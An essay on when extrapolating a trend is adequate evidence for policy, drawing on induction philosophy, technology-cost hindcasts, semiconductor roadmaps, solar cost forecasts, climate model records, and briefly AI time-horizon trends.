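# When Extrapolating a Trend Is Good Enough Evidence for Policy

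## Trends, curve fits and mechanistic models

Trend extrapolation extends a pattern fitted to past data beyond the range of those data. Demographers extrapolate census counts and engineers extrapolate component prices, and governments use both when they must set a budget or a safety rule before the relevant facts are known. The method takes little work and requires little knowledge of the subject. It also fails, sometimes badly, and statisticians and philosophers have long argued over when to trust it.

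The problem is sharpest when growth is fast. Suppose a regulator tracks a quantity that has doubled every year for several years. Its present level does no harm, but it might after two more doublings. A new rule takes a year or more to write and bring into force, so a regulator who waits for the next figure will act at least one doubling late. A regulator who waits must also still forecast. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, points out that even officials who plan to adjust policy as they learn must project the outcomes of their options.

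A current example from AI policy is a chart of the "time horizon" of leading AI systems, which METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, maintained from March 2025 to May 2026. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a system completes with 50% probability. Time horizons rise exponentially when plotted against release dates. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the chart helped prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development. They also note that the statistical model used to estimate each point does not include release dates. The exponential trend is a pattern in the plotted estimates and is not based on a theory of why AI systems improve.

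### From a line through dates to a model of causes

Methods for forecasting a town's household trash range from curve fits to mechanistic models. A curve fit is a formula chosen because it matches the data, with no claim about what produces them. For example, an analyst might draw a line through the town's yearly tonnage and read off next year's value, with the date as the only input. A regression of tonnage on its likely causes, such as the number of households and the price of collection, falls between the two. It estimates how much tonnage has tended to differ when each of them differed. A mechanistic model uses equations that represent the causes themselves. Here they would describe how households weigh a collection fee against the trouble of compacting their trash or dumping it illegally, and the analyst could change the fee in the equations and work out the result.

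The difference matters when someone changes a cause of the trend. Charlottesville, Virginia, began charging 80 cents for each 32-gallon can or bag of garbage. Armstrong's chapter *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* (1999) reports that the volume of garbage fell, but its weight fell by only 14%, or about 10% after researchers allowed for illegal dumping. A line fitted to the earlier tonnage could not have predicted these declines, because the city had no such fee in those years.

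Causal models are not always more accurate than extrapolations. Armstrong interprets the research as showing that fairly simple methods forecast as accurately as more complex ones, and Ascher warns that a complex model with poorly understood parts can add error while making the uncertainty harder to assess. Some methods combine the two approaches. Rule-based forecasting, one version of which has 99 rules, uses knowledge of the subject to weight several extrapolations.

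Armstrong advises extrapolating when the causes of a trend will keep operating as they have, and says extrapolation may also be the best choice for a forecaster who understands little about the causes. These two pieces of advice are in slight tension, because such a forecaster is badly placed to judge whether the causes will keep operating.

Forecasts also differ in whether they are conditional. A projection states what will happen if specified conditions hold, for instance if no government acts, while an unconditional forecast states what will happen. Ascher observes that many environmental forecasts are projections that assume some policy response, or none, and that this assumption rarely holds precisely. A government that acts on an alarming projection may prevent the projected outcome, which does not count against the projection but makes its accuracy hard to judge.

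The lead time of a forecast is how far ahead it looks. In a hindcast, a tester hides the later data, forecasts from the earlier data and compares the result with what happened. Forecasters can use the errors from such tests, or from real forecasts whose dates have passed, to calculate a prediction interval, the range in which a future value should fall with a stated probability. Researchers on technology costs have formulas for how these errors grow with lead time. Armstrong says the interval should be based on genuine forecasts, never on how closely the formula fits the data already in hand. Armstrong adds that even then the interval will probably be too narrow, because the calculation assumes that causes will keep their past effects.

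### Two curves with the same past

Closeness of fit is a poor guide because very different curves can fit the same early data. For example, an exponential series that starts at 1 and doubles at every step has the value 2^*t* at step *t*. A logistic series that also starts at 1 follows an S-shaped curve, almost doubling at each early step before it levels off at a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, its value at step *t* is 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 2^−*t*). The table also includes a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10,000.

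| Step | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 64 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 8 | 256 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 804 | 2,906 |

At step 4 the exponential is at 16 and the lower logistic is at 15.8, a 1.5% gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By step 12 they are at 4,096 and about 804, a fivefold difference, but anyone choosing between them at step 4 would have had only the 1.5% gap to go on.

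The equation for logistic growth shows why. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, write it as

growth per unit of time = *k* × (1 − *y*/*L*) × *y*,

where *y* is the present level, *L* the ceiling, and *k* the growth rate when nothing holds the series back. The term in parentheses is the brake. With *y* at 16 and *L* at 1,000 it equals 0.984, so the series grows almost as though no ceiling existed. Early data therefore carry plenty of information about *k* and next to none about *L*, and with a little noise a vast range of ceilings fits equally well. Perfect data need not help. Sandberg and colleagues also constructed curves whose brake stays off until the series reaches half its ceiling. Up to that point, curves with different ceilings coincide exactly, and infinitely many error-free measurements would not separate them.

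Someone who suspects that growth has a ceiling might fit an S-curve to estimate it. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, warns that whatever software one uses, the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noisier data make this bias worse. Raymond Pearl's population forecast is a classic example of the error. Pearl fitted a logistic curve to US census counts from 1790 to 1910 and, as *A General Description of Growth Trends* (2022) recounts, concluded that the population had an upper limit of 197 million. The 1970 census counted about 203 million people. A forecaster who switches from an exponential to an S-curve to avoid overestimating growth can therefore end up underestimating it.

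METR's chart has already provoked the same dispute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to the time horizons of 15 leading systems released up to November 2025. The S-curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, and its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, fell on June 6, 2025. Ge and colleagues held that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they conceded that the two errors are not directly comparable, since METR's fitting procedure minimized a different quantity. Nguyen and Fithian, whose version of the chart runs to May 2026, still describe an exponential increase, which counts against an inflection in mid-2025 but does not rule out a later one. The S-curve's much smaller error was therefore a poor guide to the next few months.

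### "It has held, so it will hold"

Written out, the reasoning behind any extrapolated doubling is short:

1. The series has doubled at every step on record.
2. The coming steps will resemble the steps on record in this respect.
3. Therefore the series will double at the coming steps.

If the measurements are sound, the record establishes the first premise. The conclusion follows from the two premises together, so the only difficulty is justifying the claim of resemblance.

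In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), Hume asked why we should expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Logic cannot supply the reason, because the course of nature could change without contradiction. Experience cannot supply it either, because every argument from experience already assumes that "the future will be conformable to the past", so using experience to justify that assumption is circular. Henderson's encyclopedia entry *The Problem of Induction*, which reconstructs the argument premise by premise, calls this assumption the Uniformity Principle.

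Hume's argument about induction shows that no trend, however long, can prove from its own data that it will continue. A run of twelve doublings is still better evidence than a run of four, and Hume himself thought only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. The argument does not help a regulator choose between forecasts, because it applies as much to a detailed model of causes as to a line on a chart.

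Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the color "grue" is closer to the problem of choosing between curves. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two hypotheses conflict about any emerald first examined after *t*. Premise 2 has the same gap, because it doesn't specify how the coming steps will resemble the past ones. They could keep doubling, or they could follow a logistic curve that has looked like doubling up to now.

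Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" just because its definition contains a date. People who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) as their basic color words would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that we favor "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in far more past projections. Entrenchment is little help in choosing between growth curves, because forecasters have long used both exponentials and logistics. In such a case, where two conflicting hypotheses both have support, neither has yet failed, and neither uses better entrenched terms, Goodman classed both as "nonprojectible".

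Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, thinks Goodman's puzzle adds less than it seems to. Norton argues that green and grue are perfectly symmetrical only in contrived settings, and that in ordinary ones further facts distinguish them. Chemists, for example, can explain why emeralds are green without referring to the date of inspection. The older problem remains, that any pattern can continue in many ways. Norton cites W. S. Jevons, who in 1874 gave examples of number patterns that persisted beyond the sample and others that did not, and warned that a law with no failures so far "may then suddenly break down". *A Material Theory of Induction* (2022) gives a general answer, that no universal rule licenses inductions and each one rests on facts that hold in its own domain. If that is right, we should look for support for premise 2 outside the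 series.

### What outside support looks like

One source is the method's forecasting record, which compares its earlier forecasts at a similar lead time with what happened. Unlike a good fit, the record includes the cases in which the method went wrong, though it is still evidence from the past and so remains open to Hume's objection. Ascher cautions that a method can work well in one period and poorly in another, and that success at short lead times cannot exclude a later change in the pattern. Armstrong's example is the construction of nuclear power plants, which trended strongly upward from 1960 to the mid-1970s and strongly downward afterward. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in the early 1970s would have had a decade of confirmation, followed by a large error. A bad record helps rule out a method, and a good one justifies some trust, mostly at the lead times it covers.

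Knowing the cause of a trend can show which curve it will follow when past data cannot. Armstrong describes an experiment in which people watched a computer simulation of duckweed spreading over a pond and had to predict when it would cover the surface. With a real pond, early measurements of the weed would reveal almost nothing about the limit to its spread, but measuring the pond would give that limit exactly on the first day, because the weed cannot outgrow the pond. The forecaster needs a value for the limit as well as a reason to expect one. Pearl had good reason to think that growing populations meet limits, but he had no independent way to find the American limit, so he had to estimate it from census data that could not determine it.

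The remaining kind of support is invariance, the economists' term for a relationship continuing to hold when someone intervenes to change one of its variables. Regulators need this more than most forecasters do, because a regulation is an intervention. Armstrong distinguishes between policy forecasts of what happens if nobody acts and forecasts of what happens under each possible measure. A trend line can provide the first kind if the causes don't change. It is close to useless on its own for the second, as Charlottesville's garbage fee shows, and the regulator has to find evidence of how people respond.

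### Admissible and sufficient

Disputes about trends often confuse admissibility with sufficiency. A trend is *admissible* if it is good enough to be considered as evidence for a decision, and *sufficient* if, together with the other evidence, it justifies a particular measure. (Courts and statutes have their own tests for both.) Critics who show that a trend might break have usually shown only that it may be insufficient, but they argue as though the regulator should ignore it.

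Without an extrapolation, policymakers usually rely on unaided judgment, which is poor at predicting fast growth. The people who watched the duckweed greatly underestimated how soon it would cover the pond. In a related experiment on pollution, people who received figures more often made less accurate predictions. A soundly measured series that doubles regularly will therefore usually be admissible as evidence, even when nobody can explain the doubling.

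Whether a trend is sufficient evidence depends on the measure it is meant to support. In the example of the two curves, the series stands at 16 at step 4, and the regulator does not know whether a ceiling exists. For step 5, the exponential gives 32 and the logistic with a ceiling of 1,000 gives 31. If there is separate evidence that anything above 25 is dangerous, the regulator can prepare for step 5 without settling which curve is right, because both forecasts exceed 25. The remaining risk is an abrupt break within a single step. The trend is not sufficient for an expensive measure that makes sense only if the series will pass 4,000 by step 12. It is still admissible, because it shows that 4,000 is a serious possibility, but the logistic fits the data about as well and never passes 1,000. The regulator would need information that the first four steps do not contain, such as where the ceiling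 is or how forecasts made eight steps ahead have fared on comparable series.

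## Technology costs and semiconductor roadmaps

A regulator who wants to forecast many steps ahead from a short record needs to know how accurate similar forecasts have been. In most fields nobody has checked, but for technology costs, researchers have assembled price records for dozens of products and run thousands of hindcasts on them. The results are perhaps the best evidence for extrapolation. The evidence from computer chips is more mixed. The industry's own forecasts of chip speed were wrong by a factor of about seven, while the famous trend in the number of transistors continued.

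### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, started with cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, milk and industrial chemicals. They dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant and tested one simple forecasting rule on the other 53. The rule is a generalized form of Moore's law, the prediction that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Under the generalized version, a technology improves by a constant percentage a year. To apply the rule, a forecaster takes the average yearly change over the last few years and continues it from the latest price.

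The choice of the latest price as the starting point matters. The traditional method draws a regression line through the logarithms of past prices and reads the forecast off the line. Suppose a shortage pushes the price of a chemical 20% above its line this year. The regression model treats the excess as a passing disturbance, so its forecast for next year drops back to the line. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

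log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + this year's shock,

where μ, the drift, is the average yearly change. Each year starts from wherever the previous year ended, so the 20% stays in the series unless later shocks happen to cancel it. After ten years, ten shocks have accumulated. In the regression model only the tenth year's own shock counts, and if costs really follow a random walk, a forecaster who trusts that model will be far too confident about distant years. The random walk also gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially at short lead times.

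The expected size of the error follows from two facts. Future shocks add up: if they are independent and each has variance *K*², then τ years of them have variance τ*K*². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift, and an average of *m* past yearly changes has variance *K*²/*m*. Looking τ years ahead multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, and so multiplies its variance by τ². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

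error variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*).

*K* is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost, τ is the lead time, and *m* is the number of past yearly changes, from *m* + 1 years of data. If *K* is 0.1, prices typically stray about 10% from trend in a year. With 16 past changes and a lead time of ten years, the term in parentheses is 10 + 100/16 = 16.25, so the variance is 0.1625 and the standard deviation is 0.40. A 95% prediction interval extends 1.96 standard deviations each way, which is 0.79 in log cost, or a factor of about 2.2. For a central forecast of $100, the interval runs from about $45 to $220.

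Future shocks and uncertainty about the drift contribute equally to the forecast variance when the lead time τ equals *m*, the number of past changes. At longer lead times, uncertainty about the drift contributes more, because its part of the variance grows with the square of the lead time, while the part from future shocks grows in proportion to the lead time. For a forecast 20 years ahead, the variance is 100*K*² with five past changes and 45*K*² with 16.

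All this assumes the forecaster knows *K*. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate *K* from the same short record. Farmer and Lafond allow for that by using Student's *t* distribution, which has fatter tails than the normal and raises the factor in the example from 2.2 to about 2.4.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by starting from every possible year in each series and using only the previous five yearly changes to forecast each later year on record, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with lead time as the formula implies, but the average squared error was about twice the expected size. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast improvement tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter, θ, which carries part of each year's shock into the next, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors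 well across all lead times. That value widens the interval in the worked example from a factor of 2.2 to about 2.9.

When Farmer and Lafond estimated θ directly from the individual series, they got an average of about 0.25 rather than 0.63, but a model using 0.25 failed their statistical tests. The larger figure may be compensating for other faults in the model, and they concede that a single θ for every technology is probably wrong. The 0.63 works as a correction to the width of the intervals but is less convincing as a description of how technologies improve.

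Farmer and Lafond treat structural breaks similarly. Several of the series contain obvious breaks, and the model has no term for them. But the breaks contributed to the observed errors that Farmer and Lafond used to calibrate their intervals, so the intervals include an average allowance for breaks. They conclude that breaks happen but are not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. This is a good answer for someone who forecasts many technologies, but someone who cares about only one has to assume that its breaks will resemble those of the other 52.

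Excluding 13 technologies is a more serious limitation. The excluded technologies include crude oil, gasoline, and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. Farmer and Lafond used each technology's complete record to decide whether it was improving, but a forecaster halfway through the record would not have had the rest of it. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, say that the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. The hindcasts therefore support the claim that a technology with an established record of improvement will probably keep improving, but they offer much less support for a guess that a new technology will start to improve.

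Technologies that improve faster are also noisier, but their trends can be informative even when the forecast interval is wide. For transistors, the average yearly change in log cost is −0.50, a fall of about 40%, and *K* is 0.24. The central forecast is that the cost will fall to 1/148 of its present level in ten years. With 16 past changes and the correction for autocorrelation, the 95% interval extends by a factor of nearly 13 either way, from a 12-fold fall to one of almost 1,900-fold. This is precise enough for a planner who needs to know whether transistors will be ten times cheaper in a decade, but not for one who needs to budget for them to within 50%.

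### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's law treats cost as a function of time. In 1936 Theodore Wright found that the unit cost of airplanes fell by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubled. This relationship, called Wright's law or the experience curve, is a power law, like many AI scaling laws. It predicts cost from cumulative production, which people can influence, instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated that the cost of solar modules falls by 23% per doubling.

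Wright's law uses more information than Moore's law, but it forecast only slightly better in Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts on 51 technologies. An earlier comparison by Béla Nagy and colleagues in 2013, on almost the same data, had the two laws roughly tied for first place among the methods tested. The two laws are equivalent when cumulative production grows at a constant rate. Under Wright's law, if log cost changes by ω for each unit of log cumulative production, and log cumulative production grows by *r* a year, then log cost changes by ω*r* a year. When *r* is constant, so is ω*r*, and a constant yearly change is Moore's law. For solar modules, ω is −0.380 and *r* is 0.318, which gives −0.121, the same as the yearly trend measured directly. Cumulative production is also very smooth, because each year's output is added to the total of all earlier years, so even an erratic industry rarely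 produces the fluctuations that would separate the two laws.

Forecasts based on time and forecasts based on manufacturing experience differ when somebody changes how much is produced. Suppose a government wants cheap solar power. If costs fall with time, it can wait and buy panels when they are cheap. If costs fall because manufacturers gain experience, panels will stay expensive for a long time if every government waits, and early subsidies will bring the price down sooner. This is the problem of invariance, and a good fit to past data cannot show which explanation is right.

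Way and colleagues chose Wright's law for their energy forecasts because it fits the intuition that more effort has more effect, but they note that experience does not itself lower costs and only accompanies things that do, such as research spending. Lafond and colleagues write that the correlation between cost and cumulative production is well established but the causal relationship is not. Causation may run partly in reverse, because people buy more of a product when its price falls. They also cite research on technologies that improved a great deal before much production had accumulated. Their hindcasts gave Wright's law the true later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have. Its forecasts are conditional on a path for production, and even with the right path they were barely more accurate than forecasts based on time alone.

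Analysts studying electrolyzers, which make hydrogen from water, can agree on the percentage by which costs fall with each doubling of cumulative production and still disagree about whether to count production in one country or worldwide, and of one design or all of them. *The structure of technological learning* compares several defensible choices and finds that they lead to materially different cost projections even when the percentage is the same. Either law is adequate for a business-as-usual forecast, but an argument for a subsidy needs evidence about what causes costs to fall, which neither law's forecasting record provides.

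### Solar costs: trends, experts and energy models

Solar power is the best-known case in which a simple trend beat more elaborate methods. Climate policy relies heavily on integrated assessment models, which simulate the energy system and the economy together. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections, from nine modeling teams, of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and every projection was below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. A system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate and $54 at 6%. It actually cost about $20. Solar modules alone had been getting cheaper by about 10% a year since 1980, and applying that rate to the whole system would have given a forecast of $35, which is still too high but far closer than any of the models' projections.

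These models represent causes, so it is odd that they predicted less accurately than a trend line. Many of them use Wright's law. But a model with perfect foresight, in which building solar panels makes them cheaper, will deploy them implausibly fast. Modelers prevent this by limiting how fast solar power can spread and by setting "floor costs" below which the price can never fall. Way and colleagues show that actual prices have repeatedly fallen below these floors. A floor cost works like the ceiling in a logistic curve. Some limit may well exist, and Gambhir (2021) mentions material shortages and the physical limits of efficiency as candidates. But the modelers had no independent measurement of the limit, and their guesses strongly influenced the results.

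Real solar costs fell faster than in the published projections that Way and colleagues plotted, even though those projections came from scenarios with aggressive climate policy and rapid innovation, where costs should have fallen fastest. The modelers don't offer their projections as forecasts, but that is a weaker defense than it seems, because a projection should still come true when its conditions hold.

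Human experts did no better than statistical extrapolation in one study of energy technology costs. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng and colleagues, 2021) took existing expert forecasts for six technologies and generated forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws using only the data available at the time. It then compared both sets with actual costs in 2019. According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary by CMCC, a research center involved in the work, the statistical methods' 5th-to-95th percentile ranges were much more likely to contain the actual cost, and their median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The sample is small, the longest lead time was ten years, and outcomes for energy technologies are correlated, so five out of six is weaker evidence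 than it would be for unrelated products. The researchers warn against concluding that statistical methods beat experts in general.

Experts can also be too optimistic about costs. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three. Experts may be better at judging a technology's characteristics than at predicting its cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study by Sievert and colleagues in which specialists rated how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customized. The researchers used the history of similar technologies to convert these ratings into rates of cost decline. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of actual costs.

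In five of the six technologies that Meng and colleagues studied, both the experts and the extrapolations gave median forecasts above the actual cost in 2019. They suspect a structural change, in which subsidies and other policies, together with social and market forces, sped up progress across the whole energy sector. Adding a standard correction for pessimism would be a mistake, because in the hindcasts on 53 technologies, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at lead times beyond 11 years.

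According to pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries far too high*, about half of the projections for 2050 are already about equal to current prices, and some put the 2050 cost of large solar plants 30% above today's. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data compilation for energy modelers, still describes many published projections for solar power and batteries as too pessimistic. The trend forecast has been more accurate so far. Starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, Farmer and Lafond gave about a 5% chance that modules would cost at least that much in 2030. By 2023 a complete large solar plant, modules included, cost roughly $0.50 per watt.

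The same paper's extrapolation of solar power's *growth* has fared much worse. Farmer and Lafond continued the historical growth rate and projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. They compared this with an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency in which solar panels generate 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar power supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only a fraction of energy use, so the extrapolation will miss by a wide margin. The agency's scenario, however, now looks too slow. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential, and that they had no good error estimates for this forecast. The hindcasts had tested cost forecasts, and their success did not carry over to forecasting the same technology's growth.

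### Roadmaps: forecasts that are also targets

Chip companies came much closer than solar manufacturers to setting their prices to match an extrapolation. Spencer and Seidel (2004), in *International Technology Roadmaps*, trace the practice to workshops that American manufacturers held in 1987 and 1988 for SEMATECH, a research consortium. In November 1992 about 200 people from industry, government and universities met in Irving, Texas, with Moore as general chair, and set out what each stage of chip manufacturing would need over the next 15 years. When the group revised the document in 1994, it assumed that Moore's law would hold for 15 more years, though many experts doubted this. The assumption survived because the participants could not agree on when or how the trend would slow. Extrapolation has this advantage in any committee, because members who expect a slowdown must also agree on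 which of many possible slowdowns to assume.

European, Japanese, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined in 1998, and the document became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors, or ITRS. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts served in 12 working groups. A coordinating committee first drew up tables of headline figures, such as the size of the smallest features on a chip in each future year. Each working group then calculated what its specialty would have to deliver to meet those figures, and color-coded the results. White meant that manufacturers had a solution and were refining it, yellow meant that they knew of one, and red meant that there was no known solution.

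The ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition* (2001) describes its tables as forecasts, or "best current estimates". But it says the headline figures rest partly on the economic benefits of keeping up the historical pace, and that they provide a "top-down business incentive" to counter the working groups' tendency toward caution. It warns that assuming every figure is sure to come true, whatever its color, is "a serious mistake".

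Publishing a target can help bring it about. A company that makes lithography machines needs years to develop a new one, and will spend the money only if it expects customers to want the machine when it is ready. Chipmakers can plan a smaller transistor only if they expect the machine to exist. A date that everyone has read solves this problem for both. Spencer and Seidel report that many organizations used the roadmap to plan development and rank investments. Andrew Kahng, an engineer who worked on the roadmaps for over 17 years, adds that government agencies used it to allocate research funds. Kahng (2013), in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, describes the purpose of the collaboration as allowing Moore's law to continue.

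On this view Moore's law was a self-fulfilling prophecy. I think the view is only partly right, though the evidence for coordination is strong.

The trend was already decades old when the 1992 group met, so the roadmap cannot have created it. Companies also beat the targets, sometimes by years. The 1999 edition projected that microprocessors would match memory chips on one important measure of feature size in 2015, and the 2001 edition moved the date to 2004. Companies may have treated the published dates as targets to beat as well as meet. Whether or not they did, they kept meeting targets partly because they kept investing money and effort, and a regulator who extrapolates the trend is assuming that both will continue.

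### The clock-speed failure

Clock speed is a good test of how much a target can achieve, because it appeared in the same tables as transistor size and the same industry worked on both. A processor's clock sets the number of steps it takes per second. For decades smaller transistors allowed faster clocks without extra heat, and in 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues explained why. If a transistor's dimensions and voltage are all reduced to 0.7 of their former values, its capacitance, the charge it must move per volt, also falls to 0.7, and it can switch about 1.4 times as fast. The power it uses is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or about half. Its area also halves, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many transistors and run 1.4 times as fast without getting hotter.

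Dennard scaling strengthens the case for extrapolation by giving a physical reason for the trend, but it requires voltage to keep falling. Dennard and colleagues pointed out in the same paper that the small current that leaks through a transistor when it is switched off does not shrink as desired. Lower operating voltages make this leakage harder to control, so voltage could not fall indefinitely.

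The industry had in any case departed from the recipe. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) reports that voltage had historically fallen to only 0.85 of its previous value with each generation, while clock frequency had doubled. Power per transistor is then multiplied by 0.7 × 0.85² × 2, or about 1.0, each generation. Since each transistor uses about the same power in half the area, the heat per square centimeter doubles.

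Editions of the roadmap up to 2000 assumed that clock speed would keep doubling with each generation. Faster transistors supplied a factor of about 1.4. Designers supplied another 1.4 by dividing the work into smaller steps, so that less had to be done in each tick of the clock. By 2001 they had little room left to do this, because each tick was already about as short as it could be while leaving time for useful computation. The working group cut projected long-term growth to 17% a year, the rate at which transistors were getting faster. The 2001 tables still projected that clock speed would rise from 1.7 gigahertz (GHz) in 2001 to 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 28.8 GHz in 2016.

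| Roadmap | Projected growth in clock speed | Growth over 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2000 | Doubling each generation | 32-fold, with three-year generations |
| 2001 | 17% a year | 10.5-fold |
| 2007 | 8% a year | 3.2-fold |
| Outlook for 2013 onward | 4% a year | 1.8-fold |

Earlier editions had given several reasons why clock speed could not keep doubling, including the cost of cooling chips that divide their work too finely. The 2007 edition explained its cut by adding, for the first time, a separate limit on the total power a chip may use. Kahng puts this limit at 130 watts, set by the market, and says that growth had to slow to 8% a year to stay within it. Transistor designers then found that even their own reduced target would cause too much leakage, which led to the 4% figure. Desktop processors on sale in 2016 ran at around 4 GHz, about a seventh of the speed in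 the 2001 tables.

In the article that gave the 28.8 GHz figure, Allan and colleagues, several of whom helped to write the roadmap, also warned that processors built with existing techniques would exceed their power limits more than 25-fold by the end of the period. Ignorance of the causes therefore does not explain an error of this size. The error arose partly because the figure was a target. A footnote in Kahng's paper describes how this worked in 2007, when the clock speeds of real products were already flattening. The group decided against projecting zero growth because it felt that doing so would stall innovation that other kinds of chip needed. To keep power constant at 8% growth, it then had to assume that designers would cut switching activity by 5% a year, an assumption that Kahng calls "magic".

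A reader who took the 8% for a forecast would have misunderstood it, and could not have discovered the mistake from the growth rate alone. Moore's law had not ended either, because manufacturers kept adding transistors and used them to put several processors on one chip. Moore's prediction was about the number of transistors, but people also applied his name to speed because the two had risen together. A rule based on gigahertz would have stopped tracking the growth of computing power in the mid-2000s, while one based on transistor counts would have kept tracking it.

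### The "red brick wall"

The roadmap groups also made the opposite mistake. In the 1999 edition, so many cells were red at the 100-nanometer generation, due in 2005, that engineers spoke of a "red brick wall" that might block further shrinking. The 2001 edition brought the wall forward to 2003 because the industry was on course to reach that size sooner than expected. One of the main worries was that the insulating layer inside each transistor had become so thin that current leaked through it. Engineers had been working on replacement materials since the mid-1990s, and in 2007 Intel began selling chips that used them. By 2013 Kahng was discussing design rules for a "16-nanometer" generation.

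Leakage caused both the barrier that engineers overcame and the limit on clock speed that they did not. A new material solved the first problem, but nothing restored the old fall in voltage to solve the second. The people best placed to tell the two kinds of problem apart in advance could not do so reliably. The 2001 edition of the ITRS acknowledged that its red cells included both values the industry would eventually reach, perhaps late, and values it would never reach, but it used the same color for both. A credible warning that no solution is known is a reason to plan for a slowdown, but it is not enough to justify a forecast that the trend will stop on a particular date.

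In 2026 transistors are still getting smaller, though much more slowly. The names of the generations, such as "2-nanometer", no longer correspond to any dimension on the chip. TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, began volume production of its 2-nanometer generation in late 2025, using a new design in which the gate that controls each transistor surrounds the channel. The company advertises about 15% more density than the previous generation, whereas in the 2001 roadmap a new generation meant a doubling.

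## Climate science: extrapolating from causes instead of dates

The chip industry's clock-speed figures were wrong partly because they also served as targets. Climate scientists don't have that problem in the physical part of their work, because publishing a projection doesn't change how much heat carbon dioxide (CO2) traps. But they have to forecast conditions that no instrument has recorded, and extending a line through past temperatures wouldn't show how those conditions would differ if emissions changed. They rely on mechanistic models instead. The earliest projections from these models were made more than 50 years ago, which is long enough to check them against measurements.

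### What the physics contributes

Radiative forcing, or *forcing*, is how much an outside influence changes the difference between the energy Earth absorbs from the sun and the energy it radiates to space, measured in watts per square meter. Each doubling of the CO2 in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square meter, and the planet then warms until it again radiates as much energy as it absorbs. How much warming that takes depends on feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapor, which is itself a greenhouse gas.

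The main reason for using such a model beyond the observed range is that much of its support comes from outside the temperature record. Physicists can measure in a laboratory how CO2 absorbs infrared radiation, including at concentrations far above today's, and energy is conserved at all of them. On Norton's account, domain-specific facts like these justify an induction.

Climate models do not derive everything from physics. Clouds are much smaller than the cells into which a global model divides the atmosphere, so modelers represent them with simplified formulas that contain adjustable numbers. These formulas are partly curve fits and may not hold in a warmer world, so a climate model needs a forecasting record as much as any other method does.

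### Seventeen old projections

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global temperature with the temperatures observed after they were published. The projections came from 11 papers, the earliest from 1970, and from the first three reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming over time included zero. Ten of the 17 projections met this test, four projected too much warming, and three projected too little.

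A projection can miss because the model responds wrongly to forcing, or because the modeler assumed the wrong forcing. Someone who understood the atmosphere perfectly in 1975 would still have been wrong about 2010 after misjudging how much coal people would burn. To separate these errors, Hausfather and colleagues also compared warming with the change in forcing. The *transient climate response* is the warming that has occurred by the time CO2 doubles, if it rises by 1% a year. The *implied* transient climate response estimates this from whatever warming and forcing a projection or a historical record contains:

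implied transient climate response = *F*₂ₓ × Δ*T* / Δ*F*.

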